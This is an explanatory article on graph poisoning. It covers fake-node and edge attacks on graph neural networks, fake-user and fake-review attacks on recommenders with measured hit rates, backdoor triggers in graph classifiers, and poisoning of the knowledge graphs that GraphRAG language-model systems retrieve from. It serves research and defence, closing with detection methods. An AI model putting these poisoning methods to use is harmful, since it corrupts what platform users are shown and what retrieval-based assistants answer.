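# Graph poisoning of recommender systems, graph neural networks and knowledge graphs used for retrieval

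## What is graph poisoning, and which systems does it affect?

Graph poisoning is an attack on an AI system through the graph it learns from or looks up facts in. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as people joined by friendships or papers joined by citations. The attacker corrupts the graph before the system uses it, usually by adding false nodes or edges, and so makes the system produce wrong outputs without changing its code.

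Three kinds of system depend on graphs in this way. A recommender system suggests products, films or places from a record of who clicked on what. A graph neural network (GNN) sorts nodes into classes, for example accounts into honest and fraudulent, using each node's data and its neighbours' data. Some language-model applications answer questions from a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which each edge represents a relation between two named things.

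Much of the data in such graphs comes from people whom the operator cannot vet. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give two examples: fraudsters who fake connections with high-credit customers to get past a credit-scoring system, and spammers who create fake followers to spread false news further.

### The three graphs

The usual notation for a graph with $n$ nodes is $G = (A, X)$. The adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ table of zeros and ones, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if an edge joins node $i$ to node $j$. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, containing any other data the system has about that node.

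A citation network is the standard example of a network of labelled nodes. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses one called Cora, which has 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links. Each row of $X$ records which of 1,433 words a paper contains. Every paper belongs to one of seven subject classes, but the model is trained on only 20 labels per class and must predict the rest. Cora's $A$ has over seven million entries and only about 0.15% of them are ones, so an attacker has many places to add a false edge.

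A recommender's graph has two sorts of node, users and items, and edges run only between the two. The underlying record is a matrix $R$ with a row for each user and a column for each item, where a one means that the user has interacted with the item. Stacking users and items into a single list of nodes gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & R \\ R^{T} & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the basic version there is no $X$ at all. A user is an ID number and a history of clicks.

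A knowledge graph consists of triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Stuxnet, uses, DLL Injection), which means that the Stuxnet malware uses a technique for running its code inside another program. A plain table of zeros and ones cannot hold both the direction and the label of each edge, so Kipf and Welling had to turn the relations into extra nodes to run their model on a knowledge graph. A language model can read the triples, or descriptions of them, as text without this conversion.

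### How each system uses its graph

GNNs work by message passing. Each node has a representation, a list of numbers that starts out as its row of $X$, and in each round the node collects its neighbours' representations and combines them with its own. In Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), one round, or layer, is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

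Here $H^{(l)}$ holds every node's representation after $l$ layers, and $H^{(0)} = X$. $\tilde{A}$ is $A$ with ones added down the diagonal, so that each node's update includes its own representation. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of node degrees, where a node's degree is the number of links it has in $\tilde{A}$. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The two $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ factors multiply the message from node $j$ to node $i$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$, where $\tilde{d}_i$ and $\tilde{d}_j$ are the two nodes' degrees.

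Under this weighting, an attacker can add a single fake node whose message outweighs every other message a target receives. For example, if a target and its three genuine neighbours all have degree 4 in $\tilde{A}$, each message, including the target's own, has weight 1/4. Attaching one fake node, with features chosen by the attacker and no other links, raises the target's degree to 5. The fake node has degree 2, so its message gets weight $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.32, compared with 0.22 for each genuine neighbour and 0.20 for the target itself.

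Kipf and Welling's classifier stacks two layers, so its prediction for a node depends on everything within two links of that node. An attacker can therefore change a node's predicted class without altering any of its features or edges, as Zügner and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. They trace this to homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be similar, which is also what makes message passing useful. For example, papers mostly cite papers on their own subject, so a paper's neighbours are good evidence about it as long as the links are real.

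Recommenders use a stripped-down form of the same operation. In LightGCN, which He, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced, each user $u$ and item $i$ starts with a learned list of numbers, an embedding, and each layer replaces it with a weighted sum of the embeddings next door:

$$e_u^{(k+1)} = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_i|}}\, e_i^{(k)}, \qquad e_i^{(k+1)} = \sum_{u \in N_i} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_i|}\sqrt{|N_u|}}\, e_u^{(k)}$$

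$N_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ has interacted with, and $N_i$ is the set of users who have interacted with item $i$. The final embedding is a weighted average over the layers, $e_u = \sum_k \alpha_k e_u^{(k)}$, with equal weights by default. The predicted score for a user and an item is the inner product $\hat{y}_{ui} = e_u^{T} e_i$, and the system recommends the highest-scoring items.

LightGCN omits the GCN's weight matrix and nonlinearity. He and colleagues dropped both after finding that an earlier recommender, NGCF, worked better without them. On the Gowalla dataset, removing them raised NGCF's recall (the share of relevant items that the recommendations recover) from 0.155 to 0.174. Their explanation is that an ID number has no content for extra layers of processing to extract. LightGCN beat NGCF by about 16% on average. Everything LightGCN learns about an item comes from its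 edges, which record who interacted with it, and anyone with an account can add an interaction.

Language models come to graphs by way of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches material relevant to a query and the model answers from it. Ordinary RAG fetches the passages closest in meaning to the query. That works poorly when no single passage contains the answer, for example when someone asks for the main themes of a large archive. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, proposed GraphRAG as a remedy. The name now covers both Microsoft's implementation and a wider family of systems that retrieve from graphs. The original pipeline runs as follows:

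1. The system splits the documents into chunks of text.
2. A language model lists the entities and relations in each chunk and describes them briefly. In a worked example, a passage about a chipmaker called NeoChip yields the entities NeoChip and Quantum Systems, and the relation that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until it went public.
3. The system merges the results. Mentions with exactly the same name become one node, and repeated relations become one edge whose weight is the number of repeats.
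4. A clustering algorithm called Leiden divides the graph into communities of closely linked nodes, then divides those again until they no longer split.
5. The language model writes a summary of each community. It takes the edges between the best-connected nodes first and stops when it runs out of room.
6. When a query arrives, the system retrieves the summaries and the model drafts a partial answer from each batch, with a score from 0 to 100 for how helpful that draft is.
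7. The system discards drafts that score zero, and the model composes the final answer from the best of the remainder.

Answering narrower questions takes fewer steps. According to *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the retriever finds the entities, relations, text chunks and summaries most relevant to the query and passes them all to the model.

Edge and colleagues describe no step that checks who made a statement. A false statement about NeoChip is attached to the same node as the true ones because the name matches, and repeating it adds weight to its edge.

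Other systems query an existing knowledge graph instead of extracting one. A survey by Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) gives the example of asking which drugs treat epithelioid sarcoma and also affect the EZH2 gene product. The system follows "indication" links from the disease and "target" links from the gene, and returns the drugs reached by both sets of links. If a drug already has one of these links, a single false triple that adds the other can put it in the answer.

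### Kinds of attack

Poisoning happens before the system uses the graph. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters the graph only when the model makes a prediction. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction between attacks at the training stage and attacks at the deployment stage.

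Attacks also differ in what they change. The early ones mostly added or deleted edges between existing nodes, or altered features. *JANUS* (2025), a paper on stealthy attacks, defines this family by the fact that the set of nodes stays the same. An injection attack adds new nodes with their own edges and leaves the existing ones alone, so the adjacency matrix grows:

$$\hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} A & B^{T} \\ B & C \end{pmatrix}$$

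The block $B$ records links from fake nodes to real ones, $C$ records links among the fakes, and the original $A$ is unchanged. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a recent shift towards injection, because altering existing edges is often impractical. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that the attacker would need permission to modify parts of the graph that belong to others, and that large modifications can set off alarms. Opening a new account needs no such permission. In recommenders, injection has been the normal form of attack from the start, and *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) defines poisoning as putting fake users into the training data. Each fake user is a new row of $R$.

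In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model wrong about particular nodes or queries. Jin and colleagues separate direct attacks, which change the target's own edges or features, from influencer attacks, which work only through other nodes. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model worse in general. Vassilev and colleagues observe that an operator can usually detect an untargeted attack by watching ordinary performance figures, since accuracy falls visibly. Targeted attacks are harder to detect this way because they hardly change average accuracy.

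Backdoor attacks plant a trigger during training. The model behaves normally until the trigger pattern appears in an input, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Of the attacks Vassilev and colleagues catalogue, only backdoors require control over both the training and test data. In *BadImplant*, Khan, Miah and Bi (2026) built a backdoor attack on models that classify whole graphs. They attached small trigger subgraphs to clean training graphs without removing anything, and used several triggers at once, each of which redirects the prediction to a different label.

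Most papers score a targeted attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted nodes or queries on which the attack achieves its goal. This rate needs to be compared with the same rate measured without the attack. Liang and colleagues, for instance, count an untargeted attack on a question as successful whenever the answer is wrong, so a system that often makes mistakes anyway will have a high ASR even if the attack has no effect.

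How much the attacker knows matters a great deal, but papers use the terms for it inconsistently. A white-box attacker knows the graph, the labels, the model and its weights. This is rarely realistic, but it tests the worst case. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, typically the data but not the model. A black-box attacker knows the least, but definitions vary. Jin and colleagues' black-box attacker still sees $A$ and $X$ and can query the model. Vassilev and colleagues use the term for an attacker with minimal knowledge or none. In Liang and colleagues' work, the black-box attacker sees neither the graph nor the documents it came from. Black-box success rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

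*GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more damage attackers can do with more access to the system. Its attacks are evasion, since they reword the query and trim the evidence retrieved for that query, leaving the stored graph intact. With the language model LLaMA3-8B, the average answer score across three question-answering datasets was 30.8 without an attack. It fell to 19.8 when the attacker could see only how the system ranked its passages, and to 14.7 when the attacker had access to the retriever's gradients, which show how each change of wording would shift the ranking. It fell to 13.9 when the attacker could also delete connecting triples. LLaMA3-8B is small and dated, so the scores matter less than the relative sizes of the drops, most of which came from the attacker with the least access.

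### Poisoning as a two-level problem

A poisoner has to choose the change before training and gets the benefit only after it. Zügner and Günnemann write this as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\hat{G})\big)$$

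- $G$ is the real graph and $\hat{G}$ the poisoned one.
- $\Phi(G)$ is the set of poisoned graphs that the attacker may choose from. Its main limit is the budget $\Delta$, the number of changes allowed: $\|A - \hat{A}\|_0 \le \Delta$, where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ. (An undirected edge takes up two entries, so a budget of $\Delta$ edges allows $2\Delta$.) Zügner and Günnemann also require that no node loses its last link and that the overall distribution of degrees barely moves, so that the attack is hard to notice.
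- $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary training loss, which measures the model's errors on the labelled nodes, and $\theta^*$ is the set of weights that makes it smallest.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack goes well.

The inner line represents the operator training the model without knowing that the graph is poisoned. The outer line represents the attacker, who anticipates that training and picks the graph that makes its result worst. $\hat{G}$ appears in both lines because a GNN of this kind trains and predicts on the same graph. A false edge therefore distorts the weights during training and also passes messages when the model classifies a node. For evasion, the inner line uses the clean $G$ instead, so the attack doesn't distort the weights.

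The attacker doesn't know the true labels of the test nodes, so can't directly compute the loss on them. For an untargeted attack, Zügner and Günnemann try two substitutes. One is $-\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$, on the assumption that a model that can't fit even its training nodes will do badly on other nodes. The other is to train a model to predict the missing labels, then maximise the error against those predictions. A targeted attack needs only the loss on the victim nodes, and Jin and colleagues sum over just those.

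Finding the most damaging changes to a graph exactly is impractical. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so there are about 6.7 trillion ways to flip just two of them, and scoring each one exactly would require retraining the model. An edge is also either present or absent, which rules out the small continuous adjustments that work on images. Attackers therefore approximate, usually by training a surrogate model, a stand-in for the system they cannot see. They plan the attack on the surrogate and rely on the damage carrying over to the real system. Zügner and Günnemann's method, Metattack, also treats the graph itself as a setting to tune.

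It is doubtful that real attackers would solve the two-level problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the successful attackers used cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. That study covered evasion attacks on images, so it is only suggestive evidence about graph poisoning. Still, results from the two-level problem are best read as estimates of how much harm an attacker could do with a given budget, and an attacker using cruder methods would probably do less.

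### Why retrieval graphs differ

GraphRAG has no inner training problem. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the poison acts through what the system looks up. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, write the pipeline as a chain of functions, and in that style the attacker's problem becomes

$$\min_{\hat{T} \in \Phi(T)} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\Big(\text{LLM}\big(q,\, r(q, g(\hat{T}))\big)\Big)$$

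where $T$ is the source text and $\hat{T}$ the poisoned text, $g$ builds the graph and its summaries, $r$ retrieves from them, and $q$ is the query. Building the index takes the place that training had. It too happens before anyone asks a question, and its errors persist in every answer that draws on the affected part of the graph.

Usually the attacker cannot edit the graph directly and can only supply or alter text. Wen and colleagues study an attacker who changes a few words in trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Liang and colleagues study one who can only add documents, and their attack, GRAGPoison, targets relations that many queries share. In both cases the attacker has to guess what graph a language model will extract from the text, unlike an attacker who flips entries in a known $A$. The false statement must then be extracted into the graph, be retrieved for the right queries and outweigh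 any true statements retrieved with it in the model's answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, reports that poison written for ordinary RAG is less effective against GraphRAG for similar reasons, and that attackers have responded with methods designed to distort the graph.

GraphRAG researchers call their attacks poisoning, although official terminology does not yet fully reflect this usage. Vassilev and colleagues use "training data control" for an attacker who poisons a model's training set and "resource control" for one who alters documents that a model reads at run time. They connect resource control with indirect prompt injection, where a third party plants material for the model to act on. Calling the GraphRAG attacks poisoning is still reasonable, because they corrupt a stored graph that exists before the query, and a false fact in it need not contain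 any instruction.

The difference also affects the clean-up. An operator who finds false edges in a GNN's training graph has to remove them and retrain the model. GraphRAG needs no retraining, but deleting the false triple is not enough, because the language model may already have included it in the summary of the triple's community and in higher-level summaries. The operator has to remove the source text and rebuild every part of the index that drew on it, which requires a record of which text each part came from.

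## How do fake users change what a recommender shows?

Anyone who can open an account can add edges to a recommender's graph. An attacker who wants to promote a product (the target item) opens a batch of accounts and has each one click on it or rate it highly. The accounts also need other activity, because an account linked only to the target has nothing in common with any real user and so does little to get the target recommended. Researchers call the other items in a fake account's history filler items, and much of the work on these attacks is about how to choose them.

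The usual measure of success is the hit rate, the share of real users whose top 10 or top 20 recommendations include the target item. An attacker can also push an item down the list by promoting its competitors, so most papers test only promotion.

### Hand-made profiles

Early attacks followed simple recipes, two of which Lam and Riedl described in 2004. In both, the fake user gives the target the top rating and also rates filler items picked at random. In the random attack, the filler ratings follow the distribution of all ratings in the system. In the average attack, each filler rating follows the distribution of that item's own ratings, so the fake user tends to like what real users like. The attacker hopes this will make the fake user resemble more real ones, since many recommenders suggest what similar people enjoyed. The later bandwagon attack includes some popular items among the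 fillers to reach the many users who rated them.

*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested all three recipes on a recommender that uses random walks. On ratings from Amazon Instant Video, fake accounts equal to 1% of the real users raised the hit rate of an unpopular item from 0.01% to about 3%, whichever recipe they followed. On the MovieLens 100K film ratings, the same recipes failed to promote unpopular items, even when the fake accounts equaled 5% of the real users.

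Part of the reason is probably the number of fake ratings relative to real ones. An unpopular item in these tests had at most five ratings, and 1% of the Amazon users is about 51 accounts, so the target's fake ratings outnumbered its real ones by at least ten to one. On MovieLens, 1% of users is only nine accounts. The dataset is also much denser, with about 59 ratings per film against 4.5 per Amazon video, so the target competes with far more real activity.

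### Fake co-visits on live sites

Some recommendations don't depend on ratings at all. Lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed" come from a co-visitation graph, in which the nodes are items and the weight $w_{ij}$ of an edge counts how often someone viewed both $i$ and $j$. In 2017, Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, studied what happens when a script supplies the views. The similarity of two items in such a system is

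$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i, w_j)}$$

where $w_i$ is the total number of views of item $i$. In the version that YouTube had published, $f(w_i, w_j) = w_i w_j$.

That formula favors obscure items. On the page for video $j$, $w_j$ is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on $w_{jx}/w_x$, the share of candidate $x$'s views that came with a view of $j$. A new video whose only views came from a script that also opened $j$ would have a share of 1, the highest possible. YouTube guarded against this by excluding videos with fewer than a certain number of views. An attacker who targets many pages at once loses some of this advantage, because each fake view paired with one page lowers the video's share on all the others.

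Yang, Gong and Cai's attacker works out, for each page, the smallest number of fake co-visits that would put the target on its list. The attacker then picks the set of pages with the most traffic that stays within the limit on fake co-visits. This calculation needs edge weights, which sites don't publish. YouTube showed view counts, so the attacker could estimate the weights from those and the recommendation lists. The other sites showed the lists but not view counts, so the attacker had to guess popularity from signs such as the number of reviews, then correct the guesses during the attack. In simulations, an attacker who saw only the lists gained almost a third as much exposure as one who knew the whole graph.

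Yang, Gong and Cai then ran the attack for three weeks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, using one computer. They promoted 20 items on each site, demoted another 20, and reported the weakness to the companies.

- **YouTube:** Each promoted video ended up on the lists of more than 200 other videos on average, and those videos had more than 600,000 views between them. Over half of the attempts succeeded. The experimenters chose only pages with 500 to 10,000 views, because more popular ones would have needed more fake visits than their computer could supply.
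- **eBay:** A smaller share of attempts succeeded. eBay gave much more weight to views by registered users, so the experimenters had to open accounts.
- **Amazon:** The attack worked on lists based on views. Amazon showed those only for items with fewer than about five recent purchases, and replaced them with lists based on purchases once sales picked up. Faking purchases costs money, so the experimenters didn't try it.
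- **Yelp:** A promoted restaurant appeared on the lists of more than 20 others. Some entries on those lists never moved, possibly because they were paid placements.
- **LinkedIn:** A promoted person appeared on about 15 more lists.

The experiment is direct evidence that an outsider with modest resources could alter recommendations on large commercial sites. But the results are old, and the sites have changed their systems since. The experiment also measured only placement on lists, not whether anyone clicked or bought.

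There is less evidence about real attackers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* that Amazon, Sony and eBay have reported attacks of this kind, but they give no figures for scale or success. Fake accounts are available to attackers. Fang and colleagues cite a study of the underground market in Twitter accounts, in which Thomas and colleagues found that half of the hijacked computers under an attacker's control ran fewer than ten fake accounts each, which makes the accounts harder to spot by internet address. This evidence doesn't establish how often such accounts change what a recommender shows.

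### How a fake user redirects a random walk

The recommender that Fang and colleagues attacked ranks items by a random walk on the graph of users and items. They name eBay and Huawei's app store as companies that had deployed graph-based recommenders. The walk starts at the user who wants recommendations and moves along edges at random, favouring edges with high ratings. At each step it may instead jump back to the start, with a fixed restart probability $\alpha$. In the long run the walk spends a stable share of its time at each node, and the system recommends the unrated items with the largest shares. Those shares, $p_u$, satisfy

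$$p_u = (1-\alpha)\,Q^{T} p_u + \alpha\, e_u, \qquad Q_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sum_z r_{xz}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the rating on the edge between $x$ and $y$, $Q_{xy}$ is the probability of stepping from $x$ to $y$, and $e_u$ is a vector with a one at user $u$ and zeros elsewhere.

A small example shows what one fake user can do. Suppose that user $u$ has clicked only on item A, that three other users have also clicked on A, and that none of them has clicked on the target T. All edges have equal weight. No walk from $u$ can reach T in three steps. The attacker now adds one fake user who clicks on A and T. The walk must go from $u$ to A, which is certain, then from A to the fake user, who is one of A's five neighbours, and then to T, which is one of the fake user's two items:

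$$1 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.10$$

With three such fakes, A has seven neighbours and three of them lead to T, so the chance is $\tfrac{3}{7} \times \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 0.21. Further fakes help less and less, and the chance can never exceed one half. (These figures leave out restarts, which scale down every three-step route by the same factor.)

The attack gets weaker as A gets more popular. If 300 other users had clicked on A, one fake would give $u$ only about a 0.0017 chance of reaching T. Filler items also weaken each route. If a fake clicks on A, T and eight other items, the walk goes from the fake to T only one time in ten, so $u$'s chance falls from 0.10 to 0.02. But the eight extra items open routes to T for everyone who has clicked on any of them. An attacker who wants to reach as many people as possible therefore has to find fillers with many users, but not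 so many that the walk rarely reaches the fake.

Finding the best fillers exactly is computationally intractable, so Fang and colleagues approximate:

1. They design one fake user at a time, and temporarily let its ratings take any value from zero to the maximum.
2. For each real user $u$ who hasn't rated the target $t$, they compare the target's share of the walk with the share of every item $i$ on the user's current list $L_u$. The loss is $\sum_{i \in L_u} g(p_{ui} - p_{ut})$, where $g(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x/b})$ rises smoothly from zero to one and $b$ sets how sharply. The loss falls as the target overtakes items on the list.
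3. They add up the losses over all these users and adjust the fake ratings, a small step at a time, to bring the total down. A penalty on large ratings keeps the profile small.
4. They keep the items with the highest values as fillers, ten by default, and discard the values themselves. Each filler gets a rating drawn from the distribution of its real ratings, and the target gets the maximum.
5. They add the finished profile to the graph and start on the next one.

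This attacker knows the algorithm and can see every rating. The hit rates below are for unpopular targets and lists of ten:

| Dataset | Budget (share of real users) | No attack | Random attack | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.42% |
| MovieLens 100K | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1.31% |
| Amazon Instant Video | 1% | 0.01% | 3.17% | 5.76% |
| Amazon Instant Video | 5% | 0.01% | 25.00% | 28.45% |

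The third row shows Fang and colleagues' headline result, a roughly 580-fold increase. Optimisation explains only part of this, since random fillers already gave an increase of more than 300-fold. Optimisation made the most difference on MovieLens, where the random attack failed completely.

The attack still beat the simpler attacks when the attacker guessed the restart probability wrongly. It also worked on matrix factorisation, a different kind of recommender that gives every user and item a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying them. But optimising the fake profiles barely helped there. For randomly chosen Amazon videos and a 1% budget, the hit rate rose from 0.01% to 41.6% with optimised profiles and to 41.4% with random ones.

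### Planning on a surrogate

Recommenders built on GNNs, such as LightGCN, learn their embeddings from the clicks, so the attacker faces the two-level problem and usually solves it on a surrogate. The attacker trains the surrogate on the real clicks plus some fake profiles, works out which changes to those profiles would raise the target's score, makes them, and trains again. WRMF, a matrix-factorisation model, is a common surrogate even in attacks on GNNs, on the theory that every recommender learns from the same record of who clicked on what.

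Fake profiles planned on one recommender can also work on others, but less well. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing attack, RevAdv, on the MovieLens-1M film ratings, using WRMF as the surrogate recommender on which the attack was planned. The top-10 hit rate rose by 32% on WRMF but by only 16% to 22% on three other recommenders, because the fake profiles were fitted too closely to the surrogate.

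Their remedy, SharpAP, adds a step between training the surrogate and improving the profiles. It shifts the surrogate's weights a short distance in whatever direction hurts the attack most, then improves the profiles against this less favourable model:

$$\min_{R^f} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\theta^* + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(\theta; R)$$

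$R^f$ contains the fake users' clicks, $R$ contains all users' clicks, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the recommender's training loss, and $\delta$ is the shift, of size at most $\epsilon$. Profiles that work across a neighbourhood of models should depend less on the particular features of any one model.

The attacker in these tests sees all the real clicks but knows nothing about the target model. The budget is 1% of users, about 60 accounts on MovieLens-1M, each with as many clicks as an average user. There are five target items, and a user counts as a hit if at least one of them reaches the top 20:

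| Recommender | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate) | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR (matrix factorisation trained on rankings) | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL (contrastive GNN) | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL (contrastive GNN) | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

SharpAP made the attack more effective on every recommender, especially those other than the surrogate. Xie and colleagues write that it boosts the hit rate by 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF, but those gains are measured against no attack. Measured against RevAdv alone, the gains are 30% and 5%.

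They also offer a proof that the method should transfer, but it assumes that the target model's weights are close to the surrogate's. That assumption is doubtful because two recommenders can produce identical scores with very different weights. For example, rotating all of a model's embeddings together changes the weights substantially but leaves every score unchanged. The measured hit rates are better evidence of transfer than the proof.

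The gains also shrink on bigger catalogues. On Amazon-book, which has 52,643 users and 91,599 items, the strongest combination of attacks used more than 500 fake accounts and raised LightGCN's hit rate from 0.158% to 0.207%, an increase of about 26 users.

Using LightGCN as the surrogate did not clearly help. It made plain RevAdv stronger against LightGCN (5.32% instead of 4.91%) but weaker against the other recommenders whose results are comparable across the two sets of tests. With SharpAP, WRMF was the better surrogate even for attacking LightGCN (6.42% compared with 6.08%), so an attacker apparently doesn't need a GNN surrogate to poison a GNN recommender.

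SGL and SimGCL add contrastive learning to a GNN. During training, they make two slightly altered versions of each node's embedding, pull the two together and push different nodes apart. This spreads the embeddings more evenly. Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that the spreading helps an attacker because it brings a promoted item's embedding closer to those of more users. Their attack, CLeaR, chooses fake profiles that increase the spread and raise the promoted item's rank.

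Xie and colleagues' tests give this idea only mixed support. On MovieLens-1M, CLeaR raised the hit rate by about 16% on both SGL and LightGCN, which has no contrastive training, and by 43% on SimGCL. On Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, SimGCL was the least affected of the three. On the contrastive models, CLeaR did about as well as general-purpose attacks. But these tests used WRMF as the surrogate, and CLeaR might do better with a contrastive one.

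An attacker can also choose fillers by looking up how items are related. KGAttack, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a public knowledge graph of item attributes, such as shared authors or genres, to find plausible items for each fake profile. It chooses among them by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with the target system's recommendations as feedback. The attacker uses the knowledge graph only to plan the attack and does not alter it.

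### Promoting one item through another

A budget of 1% means 60 accounts in a dataset of 6,000 users, but 10,000 on a platform with a million. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the budget to 0.1% or 0.05%. Their method promotes a second item, the trigger, which appeals more to the intended audience than the target does. The fake users click on both, so that the target benefits as the trigger rises in the recommendations. The trigger has much the same role as item A in the random-walk example.

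The attacker trains WRMF as a surrogate, tries one round of promotion on each candidate trigger, and picks the item whose attack loss falls furthest. The attacker then optimises the fake profiles for both items at once, with equal weight by default. On Amazon book ratings with a 0.1% budget, this method reached a hit rate of 1.14% on WRMF, against 0.53% for a trigger chosen by its current popularity with the audience.

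Mao and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the model and sees only part of the data (half of the users in their tests). The Amazon budget of 0.1% came to ten fake accounts. The target appeared in no user's top 20 on WRMF, either without an attack or with an earlier injection attack. IndirectAD also transferred to two recommenders of a different design, with a hit rate of 0.76% on each. Both were autoencoders, which compress a user's history and reconstruct it. Mao and colleagues did not test a graph-based recommender.

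These percentages describe a chosen audience of users with similar tastes, not everyone on the site. IndirectAD's own rates for that audience in the Amazon book data are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests about 1,050 people, so 1.14% would be 12 of them. With a randomly chosen audience, the rate on WRMF fell to 0.40%, and with half the budget it fell to 0.01%. (Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Spattack*, also single out a subgroup, but their attacker sends false model updates to a system trained on users' own devices and adds no edges to a graph.)

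The results on MovieLens-1M are less convincing. The 0.05% budget there amounted to one fake user, and the hit rate on WRMF rose from 5.82% to 6.20%. But the hit rate without an attack was 5.36% in one set of runs and 5.82% in the other, which is a larger difference than the attack made.

### Adding fake reviews

Some newer recommenders use reviews as well as ratings, and a language model can now write reviews cheaply. RAGAN, an attack by Yang, Li and colleagues, builds fake users that have both. It starts from the profiles of real users, preferably ones who have rated items similar to the target, and alters their ratings. A language model that also accepts images then writes a review to match each rating, guided by genuine reviews of similar products. Two other models steer the process. A surrogate recommender that uses reviews estimates how far the target has risen, and a second model classifies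 profiles as fake or real. The attack adjusts the fake profiles until they are hard to distinguish from real ones.

With a 3% budget, RAGAN's top-10 hit rate on LightGCN was 25.7% for Amazon musical instruments, 21.5% for Amazon car products and 13.1% for a sample of Yelp. The random attack's rates were 6.0%, 3.4% and 1.4%. R-Trojan, an earlier attack with cruder machine-written reviews, came second on all three datasets.

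LightGCN doesn't use review text, so the text cannot have influenced it directly. Any benefit must have come through the surrogate, which does use the text and so affected which ratings the fake users gave. Recommenders that use reviews were more vulnerable. With DeepCoNN, one such model, a budget of 0.5%, or about seven accounts, raised the share of users' lists containing the target from zero to a third in the musical instruments data.

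Those headline figures are for an attacker who can see every rating and review. With access to half of them, RAGAN's hit rate on LightGCN fell modestly, from 25.7% to 22.0% for musical instruments and from 13.1% to 11.6% for Yelp. But the datasets are small. The musical instruments data has 900 items and 1,429 users, so a promoted item competes with few others for a place in the top ten. The Amazon-book results suggest that the same methods would achieve much less in a catalogue a hundred times the size.

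## Can a recommender detect or resist fake users?

There are two basic defences against fake users. One is to find them and delete their edges before training. The other is to leave them in the graph and train the recommender so that they have less influence on it. Some systems combine the two by giving suspicious users less weight.

### What gives fake users away

The oldest detectors judge each user's ratings separately. In 2005, Chirita and colleagues proposed measuring how far a user's ratings lie from each item's average, along with features such as the number of items rated. This can expose the random attack but should mostly miss the average attack, whose filler ratings are close to each item's average.

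Later detectors look for accounts that act alike. An attacker who reuses the same filler items gives many accounts similar histories, and clustering can find these accounts even if each history looks normal on its own. Graph-based detectors use a user's position in the graph, such as how many items the user links to and how much those links overlap with other users' links. Timing can help too, because one attacker's accounts tend to act in bursts.

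Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *TH-GNN*, argue that no single signal is enough to detect fake users now that language models can write convincing reviews to go with plausible ratings. A detector that uses only reviews, for example, can't work on a site without them. TH-GNN is a GNN that combines review text and the time between each user's actions with a graph that has separate node types for users, items and reviews, and a timestamp on every edge.

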